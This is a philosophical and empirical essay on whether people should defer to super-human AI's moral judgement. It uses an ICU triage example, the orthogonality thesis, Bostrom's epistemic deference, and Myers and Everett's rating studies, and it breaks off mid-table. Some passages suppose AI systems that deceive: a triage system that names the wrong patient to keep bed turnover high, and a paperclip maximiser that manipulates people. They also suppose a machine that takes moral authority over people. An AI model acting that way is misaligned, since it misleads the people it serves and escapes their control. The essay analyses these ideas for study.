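# Seeing machines as super-human, and what it does to human moral judgement

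## What does it mean to call a machine super-human and to defer to it morally?

Moral deference means accepting another's judgement about right and wrong because of who or what made it, instead of weighing the reasons oneself. People have long deferred in this way to clergy, elders and professional bodies, and machines are a newer candidate. AI systems now outperform experts at a growing number of tasks, and people who see this may conclude that the systems also make better moral judgements. Philosophers ask whether deferring to a machine could ever be justified, while psychologists study how often people do it and how it affects their behaviour and sense of responsibility.

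The manager of a hospital ward has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A computer system that predicts survival better than any doctor displays the name of the patient who should have the bed.

To choose a patient, the system has to forecast what will happen to each one and then rank their claims to the bed. Suppose it forecasts that a forty-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving with the bed and 60% without it, while an eighty-year-old has a 45% chance with it and 15% without. If the bed should go to the patient most likely to survive with it, the younger one gets it. If it should go where it saves the most lives on average, the older one gets it, because the expected number of survivors is then 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, compared with 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95 if the younger one does. If the aim is to save the most years of life, and the younger patient has forty years ahead and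 the older one five, the younger one gets it, because the bed adds 0.20 × 40 = 8 expected years for the younger patient and 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 for the older. A rule that puts the sickest first favours the older patient.

The people in this story disagree about which rule to apply, not about the four forecasts, and clinical ethics has no settled answer. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* describes the sickest-first principle, which it links to the Hippocratic Oath, and another that rewards a patient's value to society, such as past volunteer work. *Admission to intensive care*, which deals with very old patients, describes how scarce beds go to those more likely to benefit, and raises the possibility that a lottery might be fairest to the individual. So a system could forecast perfectly and still leave entirely open how to weigh patients' claims, which is the moral part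 of the decision.

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar distinction between implicit and explicit moral machines. An implicit moral machine, such as a survival predictor, is not meant to solve moral dilemmas, but its mistakes can hurt people. An explicit one has to choose between competing claims or principles. The ward system becomes an explicit moral machine when it displays a name instead of percentages. This change is easy to miss because the screen looks much the same.

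Forecasting and weighing are also harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests, because someone has to decide what to forecast, such as survival to discharge or survival for a year, and which facts the forecast may use. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* concludes that, at least for livers, a forecast of how a patient will behave should count in the same way as a forecast of how a disease will progress, which is a moral judgement about the inputs to a prediction.

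### Super-human at what, and compared with whom?

A super-human machine outperforms the best humans at some important task. The label describes only performance at that task, so we can't infer anything about the machine's morals from it. The standard is also higher than headlines tend to imply, because machines are seldom compared with the best humans.

A recent case is Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, in which one language model simulates a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges whatever diagnosis the others favour. Microsoft published its results on 22 October 2026. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, 2026), the system got about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, while physicians who could look things up got about 36%. Those physicians were generalists (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist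 doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026), and the test took place under controlled simulation conditions (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). The best humans at a hard neurological case are neurologists, so outperforming generalists does not by itself make the system super-human.

One prominent study dropped the word "superhuman" from its title and abstract before journal publication, although its results hardly changed. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, tested OpenAI's o1 models against physicians and claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". *Science* published the work on 30 April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026).

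The results show why the milder wording was wiser. On 76 real emergency-room patients at a Boston hospital, o1 named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, at triage in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two attending physicians. By admission, with more information available, o1 reached 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%, so o1 led the better physician by two patients. On six older test cases, its 20-point lead over physicians just missed statistical significance. It also did not list significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. All the tests used only text, with no images and no patient in the room. However, OpenAI has since replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

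The ward system forecasts who will live rather than diagnosing illness, and the evidence that machines outperform doctors at forecasting is thinner. *Multimodal deep learning model for prediction of prognosis* (2025) tested a model on 106 patients with inflammation of the central nervous system. The model's accuracy was 88.7% and that of senior neurologists was 83.0%, a difference of six patients. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* (October 2026) compared four AI systems' forecasts with what happened to the patients. One matched the outcomes reasonably well, and two consistently overestimated how ill people were. *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality* (Matos, Roepke and colleagues, 2026) checked triage models meant for catastrophes and found that they were not valid predictors of death in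 hospital. Hospitals do not now have a ward system that beats every doctor at predicting survival, though it is reasonable to suppose that they will in the near future.

A forecast about a patient can be checked against whether the patient lives or dies, but no such outcome shows whether a moral verdict is right. Anyone who calls a machine super-human at weighing people's claims must first say what would count as doing it well, and the competing triage rules show how far people are from agreeing on that.

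### Four things to do with a verdict

Suppose the screen shows the eighty-year-old's name. The manager might treat the fact that a good system picked the older patient as one consideration among several, and weigh it with what the nurses have told her and what she believes about fairness before she decides.

Or the system's reasons might persuade her. It shows how much the bed would improve each patient's chance of survival, she sees that the older patient would gain more, and she comes to think that this is what matters. If she learned the next day that the system was faulty, she could keep her view, because she can check the grounds for it herself. But many systems give no reasons, and a patient's name alone on a screen gives her little to be persuaded by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* explains that a machine-learning system is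 typically opaque even to experts, who cannot tell which pattern produced the output.

If the manager defers, she concludes that the older patient should have the bed *because the system picked him*. If she then learned that the system was faulty, she would have no reason left for her belief. She defers morally only when she accepts the system's ranking of the patients in place of her own. If she takes its survival percentages on trust but weighs the patients' claims herself, she is relying on an expert in the ordinary way, much as she relies on a laboratory for a blood count.

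Delegation differs from all of these because the manager hands over the decision itself. The system assigns the bed and the porters move the patient. The manager may have no opinion about the assignment, or may even think it wrong, because delegation concerns who acts and doesn't require any change in what a person believes.

The first three are hard to tell apart from outside, and this has already led to a doubtful interpretation of data. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield discussed the *Science* study's experiment on managing patients. Physicians using GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41%, the model alone 42%, and physicians without it 34%. He took this to suggest that doctors "may unconsciously defer to the AI's answer". That is possible, but doctors whom the model had persuaded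 would get the same score. In a diagnosis experiment that Brodeur and colleagues also report, the model alone scored 92%, physicians with access to it 76%, and physicians without it 74%. Those doctors made almost no use of a model that was better at diagnosis than they were. We can't tell from scores which of these things a person is doing. We have to ask for her reasons, or change the reasons and see whether her verdict changes.

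### Pre-emption

The strict notion of deference comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. In his account, an authority's decision replaces reasons that the person would otherwise have weighed. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz as saying that the decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others".

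There is an argument for this kind of deference, even if it sounds like blind obedience. Raz held that an authority's directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. An arbitrator's ruling, for example, already takes account of what each side said, so a party who adds his own arguments back on top of it counts them twice. Likewise, if the system's survival forecast already allows for the patient's age, a manager who lowers it "because he's eighty" makes the forecast worse.

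Linda Zagzebski, in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, extended pre-emption from action to belief. She argued that when a person recognises that an authority believes something, that fact should replace her other reasons for or against believing it. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls this approach "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) holds that a person should neither always add the authority's view to her own reasons nor always replace them with it. This middle position is appealing in the ward example. If a nurse saw the patient collapse a minute ago and the system has no record of it, a manager who replaces her own reasons with the system's view ignores the most important one.

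Deferring to the system's moral verdict is harder to justify. Raz's argument works only if the authority has taken into account the reasons that apply to the person who defers. Suppose the system maximises expected survivors and gives no priority to the worst off. If the worst off do have a special claim, the verdict leaves it out. Letting the verdict replace her own reasons is meant to keep a manager from counting them twice, but here she would not count that claim at all. Better forecasting would not fix this. Himma's title makes a different objection, that being smarter doesn't give anyone the right to tell others what to do.

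### Competence, motivation and responsibility

People who call a machine "moral" may mean that it has moral competence or that it has moral motivation. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, separated the two in questionnaires about a fictional system called OmegaAI. Moral competence covered knowing the moral norms people hold, predicting when an action will turn out well or badly, and being able to justify the action. Moral motivation covered caring about avoiding harm, wanting to help others, and being fair. They illustrate the difference with the intelligent psychopath, who may understand moral norms quite well but feel no motivation to follow them.

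An AI system on a hospital ward could have considerable moral competence and no moral motivation. It might explain sickest-first triage better than the hospital's ethics committee does, and predict exactly which families will complain, while its actual goal is to keep bed turnover high. Moral competence plausibly grows with intelligence, since it includes predicting harm. It is a much stronger claim that moral motivation grows too. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system need not be more morally motivated.

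"Responsibility" can also refer to feeling responsible, being blamed or deserving blame. Suppose the manager follows the screen and the patient who goes without the bed dies. She may feel guilty, or she may feel that the decision was never really hers. The family, the hospital board or a court may or may not blame her. Whether she deserves blame is a moral question that depends on what she knew, what she could have checked and how much choice she had. Neither her feelings nor the board's ruling can answer it, since a board might punish a manager who feels no guilt and did nothing wrong. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable because a machine helped produce it, so it concerns who deserves blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that people may also try to *evade* responsibility after a machine does harm,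 but evasion doesn't show that no one was responsible.

### The chain

The worry about super-human machines and moral judgement involves five steps. People see a machine as surpassing humans at something, infer that its moral judgement is also better, defer to its verdict, and act differently as a result. Responsibility then shifts, in one or more senses of the term. Each step needs its own evidence, and existing findings show that one step can easily fail to lead to the next.

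A machine may outperform doctors without anyone noticing, so its ability alone doesn't make people see it as super-human. In the emergency-room experiment, the two physicians who graded the diagnoses did not know whether a human or a model had written them, and in 84% and 94% of cases they answered that they couldn't tell. An impressive product may also seem further ahead than it is.

Seeing a machine as super-human also doesn't guarantee that people will accept it. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a 2021 survey in which a representative sample of Germans guessed that human experts go wrong 20–30% of the time when they predict loan defaults or reoffending. The same people wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. A machine with a 15% error rate would have fallen short of that standard, even though it would have beaten the experts by the respondents' own estimate.

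Similarly, people may infer that a more intelligent machine is more moral without deferring to it. Myers and Everett asked people to imagine that an AI had suddenly become far more intelligent. Participants then rated it as more moral and more trustworthy, but did not rate it as any less dangerous. These were ratings of an imaginary system on a seven-point scale, and someone can rate a machine as highly moral but never let it influence a decision about a bed. Conversely, a manager who is short of time may delegate that decision to a system whose morals she has never thought about. Her conduct then changes without any moral inference or deference.

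Calling someone "responsible" can mean that people blame them or that they deserve blame. Bonnefon and colleagues report that when a self-driving car crashes on its own, people blame it more than they would blame a human driver for a comparable crash, but when car and driver both fail to prevent a crash, people blame the driver more than the car. This is good evidence about whom people hold responsible, but the experiments did not test whether the driver deserves the blame.

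## Which moral paradigms follow if a machine surpasses us?

Suppose the hospital replaces its triage system with a machine that is better than people at nearly everything, including forecasting, law and explaining its own reasoning. The ward manager could believe what it tells her about right and wrong, obey it, learn from it, guard against it, or put its needs ahead of her patients'. Philosophers have defended or at least explored each response. The responses rest on different premises, and only some require the machine to be morally wiser than she is.

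### A moral authority to believe

According to ideal observer theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Versions of it go back to David Hume and Adam Smith, and Roderick Firth gave the theory its modern form in 1952. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake and no passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

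No person comes close to this, and a machine might come closer. It could know far more than the manager does and treat like cases alike at any hour. But the theory defines rightness by the observer's reactions, so it matters that the observer is otherwise normal, and a machine might have very strange reactions or none. It may not be free of outside interests either, because the company that provides it has a stake even if the machine itself does not. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, describe people's relationships with AI systems as "layered" because that company also shapes the interaction.

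In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu drew on Firth to propose an artificial moral adviser, a system that tells people what they ought to do. It needs only the facts that bear on the decision, and it works from the user's own principles. If the manager tells it that saving the most lives comes first, it names the eighty-year-old. It might add that last month she gave a bed to the patient most likely to survive, which her principle didn't support. The adviser is an authority on how to apply her principles, but she still chooses them.

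Nick Bostrom goes further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His principle of epistemic deference holds that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. He was discussing which values to build into such a machine, and argued that any moral theory we wrote down today might contain serious mistakes, so it could be better to let the machine work out what we should have written. A manager who accepts the principle adopts the machine's ranking of the patients even when it contradicts her own moral convictions.

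The words "whenever feasible" limit the principle, because deferring is feasible only if people can build a machine that reports its beliefs honestly and can recognise that they have succeeded. Some philosophers prefer a weaker principle of epistemic heed, under which people use their own reason as much as they can while paying attention to the superintelligence's conclusions. Whether a person should defer in a particular case depends on more than the machine's general reliability, as a later section explains.

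### A ruler

Thinking about safety leads Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, to consider a machine that people can't ignore. If people merely believe what a machine says, they can still ignore it.

A powerful machine is safe only if its goals match our values. But we do badly by the standards we would want it to meet. People find it easy to overlook the suffering of strangers, and a machine that learned to do the same would be dangerous even to the people who built it. So for safety's sake we should want it to be ethically better than we are. Price and Vold conclude that general intelligence and moral reasoning come as "a package", and that if we give machines general intelligence, we will have to give them moral authority too.

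Price and Vold are uneasy about machines that surpass us morally. People would first have to tell the machine what to look for, and they disagree about that among themselves. A machine that keeps to the moral high ground can also be expected to discourage people from leaving it, so they might lose the freedom to favour their own group, for example. Price and Vold point out that losing the freedom to keep slaves was progress, but they also ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". Their example closest to clinical practice is a machine that allocates health care more fairly and efficiently than people can, and so takes away some of senior doctors' discretion.

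The argument from safety to authority is weak. Safety gives us a reason to want a machine with good values, but good values don't give it authority, just as they don't give a scrupulous nurse the right to run the hospital. Kenneth Himma's objection that being smarter gives nobody a right to tell others what to do applies equally to being kinder. Price and Vold could answer that a sufficiently powerful machine acting on its values will restrict people's choices whether or not anyone has given it the right. That may be true, but it wouldn't make the machine's power legitimate. Someone would still have to explain why the manager owes the machine obedience when she never agreed to it, can't vote it out, and may not be able to follow its reasoning well enough to appeal.

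### A teacher

Suppose instead that the manager asks the machine to make her a better judge. It points out that her last ten decisions favoured patients whose families visited often. She hadn't noticed, but she agrees that visits shouldn't count, and next month she decides differently without consulting it. On this view, the machine must notice errors that she misses, and she must recognise them once it points them out. She doesn't have to take any moral claim on trust, though she does need to make an effort and have some willingness to hear that she has been unfair.

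How the machine should behave depends on its role as well as its wisdom. Earp and colleagues argue that people judge conduct by the relationship in which it occurs. For example, a boss may give orders to an employee, but the employee may not give orders to the boss. They imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot replies that it can't discuss personal matters and changes the subject. This would be a serious failure in a mental-health screening app, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. Similarly, a machine that withholds its verdict so that the manager has to think is helpful in a training session but dangerous when a patient is deteriorating. Designers have proposed "Socratic" assistants that withhold answers in this way and question users instead.

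The machine could teach a person only what she can understand. If its best moral reasons were beyond human understanding, she would again have to decide whether to take its word.

### A power to keep in check

More suspicious people accept the machine's abilities but deny that these give it any authority to instruct people. They conclude that people must keep control, so the manager should remain able to overrule the machine and should never treat fluent talk about morality as proof of authority.

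Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, gives reasons to distrust three designs. He calls a machine "inhuman" if it follows moral rules without understanding them in anything like the way people do. His examples include Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it learns from human behaviour. Since people both wage wars and struggle to end them, their behaviour would teach the machine contradictory things. Russell suggests that the machine should ignore preferences for other people's suffering. Arvan replies that if programmers define such preferences as behaviour that makes others scream or weep, the machine would plausibly free convicted criminals, try to stop the Allies from fighting the Nazis, and prevent parents from sending a misbehaving child to her room.

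A "better-human" machine would understand morality somewhat as we do, with some of our errors corrected. Arvan thinks removing some errors could magnify others. A "human-like" machine would probably repeat our moral failures. It might also be conscious, with a will of its own and a claim to rights. People would then have to work out how much control they and the machine may fairly exert over each other, which is the "new control problem" in his title.

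Checking individual verdicts won't be enough to keep such a machine under control. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. They could trust it anyway because they knew it was trying to win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the safety of a general intelligence likewise depends on verifying what the system is trying to do, which is much harder than listing the moves it mustn't make.

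### A being whose interests outweigh ours

All of these views are about whose judgement to follow. One can also ask whose welfare counts, and how much. A newborn baby matters enormously but has no moral advice to give, so a machine's moral importance is a separate question from its moral wisdom.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky link moral status to sentience, the capacity to feel, and to sapience, which includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. They argue that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. They suggest that denying this would be similar to racism. Their principle could give a machine the same moral status as a human, but not a higher one, and it doesn't show that any machine is conscious.

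Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. It might have vastly more of something that already matters, such as the capacity for happiness or for rational thought. It might have some capacity that we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be unclear how many people it is. A machine that can split into a hundred copies and merge again could count as one person, a hundred, or something in between.

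Schwitzgebel also raises the main difficulty with the idea that more capacity brings more standing. We don't give extra moral weight to people who feel joy and misery more intensely or reason better than others. It seems that anyone above some threshold counts fully and equally, in which case a superintelligence above it would be our equal. To outrank us, it would need so much more of the relevant capacity that it became a different kind of being. Alternatively, its interests might be larger than ours, so that it got more consideration in practice despite having equal status. In either case, the manager might have to put the machine ahead of her patients, but she would still have no reason to take its advice about them.

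### From "more capable" to "morally wiser"

Believing the machine on moral questions, in Bostrom's strong sense, depends on a step from its abilities to its morals. So does obeying it, if the reason for obeying is that it knows best. Written out in full, the step looks like this:

1. The machine is more capable than any human: it predicts, plans and reasons better.
2. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
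3. A more capable reasoner finds more of these moral truths.
4. So the machine knows more about right and wrong than any human does.
5. The better an agent knows what is right, the more strongly it wants to do it.
6. So the machine is better motivated than any human.
7. So the machine is morally wiser than we are, and its verdicts deserve more trust than our own.

People who move straight from (1) to (7) may not notice that they are relying on anything in between. The next section examines the evidence on how many people make that move.

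Even someone who only wants advice cannot stop at (4), because an adviser must be truthful as well as knowledgeable. A machine that knew which patient should have the bed might name someone else if its goal were to keep bed turnover high. The manager therefore needs some assurance about its motives even if she never lets it act.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths. If moral statements only express attitudes, or hold only relative to a culture, then a machine could not discover moral truths of the kind described in (2). A weaker argument would still be possible, in which the machine works out what people would value if they thought for long enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed giving a superintelligence roughly this goal, under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". Arvan doubts that people's values would converge. Philosophers have been reflecting for a very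 long time, and they still include Kantians, utilitarians, Aristotelians and people who doubt that there are any moral truths.

The same disagreement is evidence against (3), the claim that capability finds moral truth. It is not decisive, because people may simply not be intelligent enough yet to settle moral questions. But intelligence may not settle them at all. A chess program can improve by playing because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A machine that learns ethics from people's approval gets no such signal, so it learns what people approve of, whether or not it is right.

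Still, many moral mistakes involve false beliefs about facts or special pleading, and defenders of slavery made both kinds. A better reasoner should catch such mistakes more often, so (3) is plausible for part of morality. It is much less plausible for the choice between triage rules, which people dispute even when they agree on the forecasts.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom, who recommends deferring to a superintelligence, is also the best-known source of the main objection to (5), the claim about motivation. In a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, he named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His stock example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could understand every moral argument ever written and use that understanding to persuade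 people to give up their steel.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including making paperclips. One of his arguments starts with a machine that only answers questions, and answers them superbly. If someone asked it how to make the most paperclips and connected its answers to equipment that carried them out, the combination would behave like a very intelligent agent that wants paperclips. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to claim that a machine able to plan superbly for other goals couldn't plan for this one. Armstrong made exceptions for goals that are too complex to build in and for goals that concern the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid.

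Bostrom's two positions are consistent, because the orthogonality thesis does not contradict (4). There may be moral truths, and the machine may know them better than we do. The thesis is only that knowing them does not guarantee caring about them. This is why his principle of deference depends on first building a machine that we can trust to report what it knows.

The thesis is about whether a clever machine could have bad goals, not how likely it is to have them, and developers try hard to give their systems good ones. But then the evidence that a machine is moral has to come from how its developers trained it and how it behaves in tests, rather than from its intelligence.

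### Does knowing what is right make an agent want to do it?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly, and that people who seem to do so have misjudged what is good. If he was right, a machine that turned the world into paperclips would lack the most important knowledge. This supports (5) but weakens (3), because if moral knowledge is deep enough to always motivate whoever has it, we have much less reason to expect it from skill at prediction and planning. Socrates noticed this problem himself. In the *Apology*, he says he questioned craftsmen and found that, because they knew their crafts well, they wrongly thought they were also wise about the most important matters.

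Immanuel Kant gives a different reason for optimism. He held that the moral law binds every rational being, whatever it wants, and that a perfectly rational will would follow the law without struggle. People know the law but break it because their inclinations pull the other way. A machine with no hunger, fear or vanity might therefore behave better than we do. However, Kant distinguished moral reason from skill at getting what one wants, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean that kind of skill, which includes prediction, planning, and fitting means to ends. A machine could have an enormous amount of this skill and still lack reason in Kant's sense, so Kant's ethics is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

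Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, tries to close this gap by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity. David Enoch replies that a being could be a "shmagent" rather than an "agent" in her demanding sense, doing everything an agent does except taking on that commitment. A paperclip machine would presumably have no reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent.

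Some philosophers hold that goals, like plans, can be irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains in the usual way, except that he would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He has the facts right and may plan efficiently, yet his preference looks irrational. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or irrational, and that fully rational agents would come to want the same things. On this view, a fully rational machine would want to do what is right.

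Bostrom can concede all this. Parfit's man may be irrational, but he would still be a formidable opponent, and Bostrom's thesis concerns that sort of ability. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that people who warn about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" inconsistently. These people rely on a broad notion of intelligence to argue that machines will surpass us in general, but a broadly intelligent being can presumably reflect on its goals. They then switch to a narrow notion to argue that such machines might still pursue a goal like making paperclips.

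That is a fair criticism of some arguments about AI risk, but it doesn't support the argument from capability to moral wisdom. If "capable" is meant narrowly, nothing follows about the machine's goals. If it is meant broadly, calling a machine more capable than us already implies that it reasons well about what is worth pursuing, and scores in diagnosis or mathematics don't show that.

### Does the word "super-human" demean people?

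The argument so far assumes that a machine could surpass us. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor says she thinks talking this way already does harm. She argues that "superhuman" means human but more so. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do, but more intensely. Flying doesn't make him superhuman, since a rocket can fly too, and we don't call cheetahs superhuman for outrunning us. In her view, an AI system feels nothing, and even the most ordinary person can do vastly more than it can. She thinks calling it superhuman treats everything it lacks as if it didn't count.

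Vallor describes raising this with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, at a conference in September 2023. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". He interrupted her question to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. At first he wouldn't grant that human intelligence goes well beyond what current AI tools do, though he later took a more conciliatory tone. Vallor sees in this a habit of measuring people by their output, which she traces throughout the industrial age. *The AI Mirror*, a review of her book of the same name in Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes her warning about a "gradual erosion of human moral and political confidence in ourselves and one another".

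The best reply is that Bengio's definition, read literally, isn't about what people are or what they are worth. Chess players have used superhuman programs for decades without deciding that the programs are better companions than people. Avoiding the word "superhuman" wouldn't make machines any less capable. The study of OpenAI's o1 dropped the word from its title, and its results hardly changed. Bengio's warnings about losing control of AI don't depend on machines having feelings, and Vallor herself wants powerful systems governed more effectively.

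This reply defends careful use of the word, but Vallor objects mostly to careless use. She is right that people can slide from "better at these tasks" to "better", which is the jump from (1) to (7) again. Her claim that the word itself erodes people's moral confidence is empirical, and she supports it with anecdotes rather than measurements.

### Oracles and idols

The Catholic Church has criticised the framing on religious grounds. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Pope Francis approved, warns that people who turn to AI as a being greater than themselves risk "creating a substitute for God". It says AI may be more seductive than the biblical idols, which had mouths but couldn't speak, because AI can speak or at least seems to. It also calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", because people design it, train it on human material and keep it running, and concludes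 that those who worship it are worshipping themselves. The note adds that wisdom of the heart "cannot be sought from machines".

A year later, Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), returned to the subject in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, criticising "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend and an "oracle" of all advice. He is concerned there more with thinking in general than with moral judgement, and warns that people who avoid the effort of thinking for themselves may lose the ability. When CBS News asked Cardinal Michael Czerny in 2026 if Leo feared that AI was taking God's place in some people's lives, Czerny said that he did, and added that many things come to stand in for God and "we call them idols".

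A defender of machine advice can reply that deferring to something doesn't require worshipping it. The manager can regard the machine as a fallible product of human engineering and still think it judges better than she does, just as she might think a wise colleague does. A machine can also surpass the people who built it, as Deep Blue did at chess. The Church can hardly object to all moral deference, because it asks Catholics to accept its own moral teaching. Its objection has to be that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to defer to. Readers who don't share its account of the human person will want a further argument.

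Leo's warning about unquestioning reliance doesn't depend on theology, and the reply doesn't answer it. In the same message, he says that the machines can become "allies", provided that people learn to think critically about them and check their sources elsewhere, so he isn't asking people to give them up.

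## Do people take a more capable machine to be a more moral one?

People may assume that a more capable machine is also morally wiser, even though that inference is hard to defend. Myers and Everett looked for this assumption in nine studies with, by their count, 3,895 participants, recruited in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They describe all nine studies as pre-registered, meaning that they recorded their plans beforehand and couldn't choose analyses to fit the results, but in one line of their supplement they make an exception for Study 1a.

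### A machine that suddenly becomes more intelligent

People who think a machine is intelligent may also think it is moral simply because they like machines, without inferring one from the other. To isolate the inference, Myers and Everett used a design they call augmentation. Participants read about an agent, rated it, read that a breakthrough had drastically raised its intelligence, and rated it again. The agent was the fictional OmegaAI or, for some participants in the later studies, a man called Tom, who took a newly developed pill. The story gave neither of them new goals or values, so any increase in the moral rating came from the participants' own assumptions.

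Study 2b is the most informative because it combined this design with a narrow definition of intelligence and separate questions about moral competence and moral motivation. The 362 participants read that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, which is roughly how the word is used in the orthogonality thesis.

Participants expected the more intelligent OmegaAI to know more about morality, which is reasonable. Its rating for moral competence rose from 2.22 to 4.73 on a seven-point scale. But they also expected it to care more about morality. Its rating for moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51, about one standard deviation (d = 1.07), which psychologists count as large, while Tom's rose from 3.94 to 4.78 (d = 0.56). Trust in OmegaAI rose from 2.48 to 4.52 (d = 1.05), while trust in Tom showed no statistically significant change (4.29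 to 4.48).

Participants had a low opinion of the unintelligent OmegaAI and a middling one of the unintelligent Tom, so OmegaAI had more room to improve. After the breakthrough, they still rated it slightly below Tom on moral motivation and about level with him on trust. This suggests that people are not more gullible about machines than about other people. Perhaps they assume that even an unintelligent person has some ordinary decency, but that a machine must be intelligent to have any. Myers and Everett similarly suggest that people may think of human morality as intuitive and machine morality as something that has to be computed.

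Some of the change may have come from people feeling that a second rating, given after a dramatic story, should differ from the first. But that can't explain all of it, because trust in Tom hardly changed. The result also doesn't depend on rating things twice. In Study 2a, 353 people each read only one description, and those who read about a highly intelligent OmegaAI rated its moral motivation at 4.03, compared with 2.77 among those who read about an unintelligent one.

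In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked 365 people how far the breakthrough would change each trait, on a scale from −50 (drastically reduced) to +50 (drastically increased). The average answers for OmegaAI were +19 for moral competence and +14 for moral motivation. For Tom they were +19 and +12, and the differences between the two were too small to be reliable. So on average, people endorse the inference from greater capability to greater morality even when asked about it directly. But the standard deviation for OmegaAI's moral motivation was 15, larger than the average, which suggests that a sizeable minority expected little or no change. The published figures are averages, so they don't show what share of people make the inference.

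In Study 3, among participants who expected the same gain in moral motivation, those who expected a larger gain in moral competence trusted the agent slightly less. Myers and Everett presume that these participants thought the agent would learn more about morality without becoming more caring.

### More moral than before, but not more moral than people

A machine can seem much more moral than a less capable one without seeming more moral than a person. In eight of the nine studies, participants also compared the agent with an average human, on a scale from −3 (much less moral) to +3 (much more moral). Myers and Everett's supplement shows that in six of the eight, participants rated even the highly intelligent AI below the average person. In Study 2a they rated it about the same. They rated it higher only in Study 2b, by 0.41 points for moral competence and 0.35 for moral motivation.

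This matters for deference because the ward manager has a reason to adopt the machine's ranking of her patients only if she thinks it judges better than she does. Judging as well as the average person probably wouldn't be enough, because most people believe they are morally better than average, as Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay found in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017). On average, participants in the machine studies moved their rating of the machine from "hardly moral" to "somewhat moral", which is far from treating it as an oracle.

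The size of the gain also depends on the story. The table shows average ratings of the AI on the seven-point scale. In Pilots C and D and Studies 1b and 2b, the same people rated it before and after the breakthrough. In the others, separate groups read about a less intelligent and a more intelligent AI. For Studies 2a and 2b, the morality column shows ratings of moral motivation.

| Study | Morality | Trust | Danger |
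|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Study 1a | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | 2.77 → 4.03 | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
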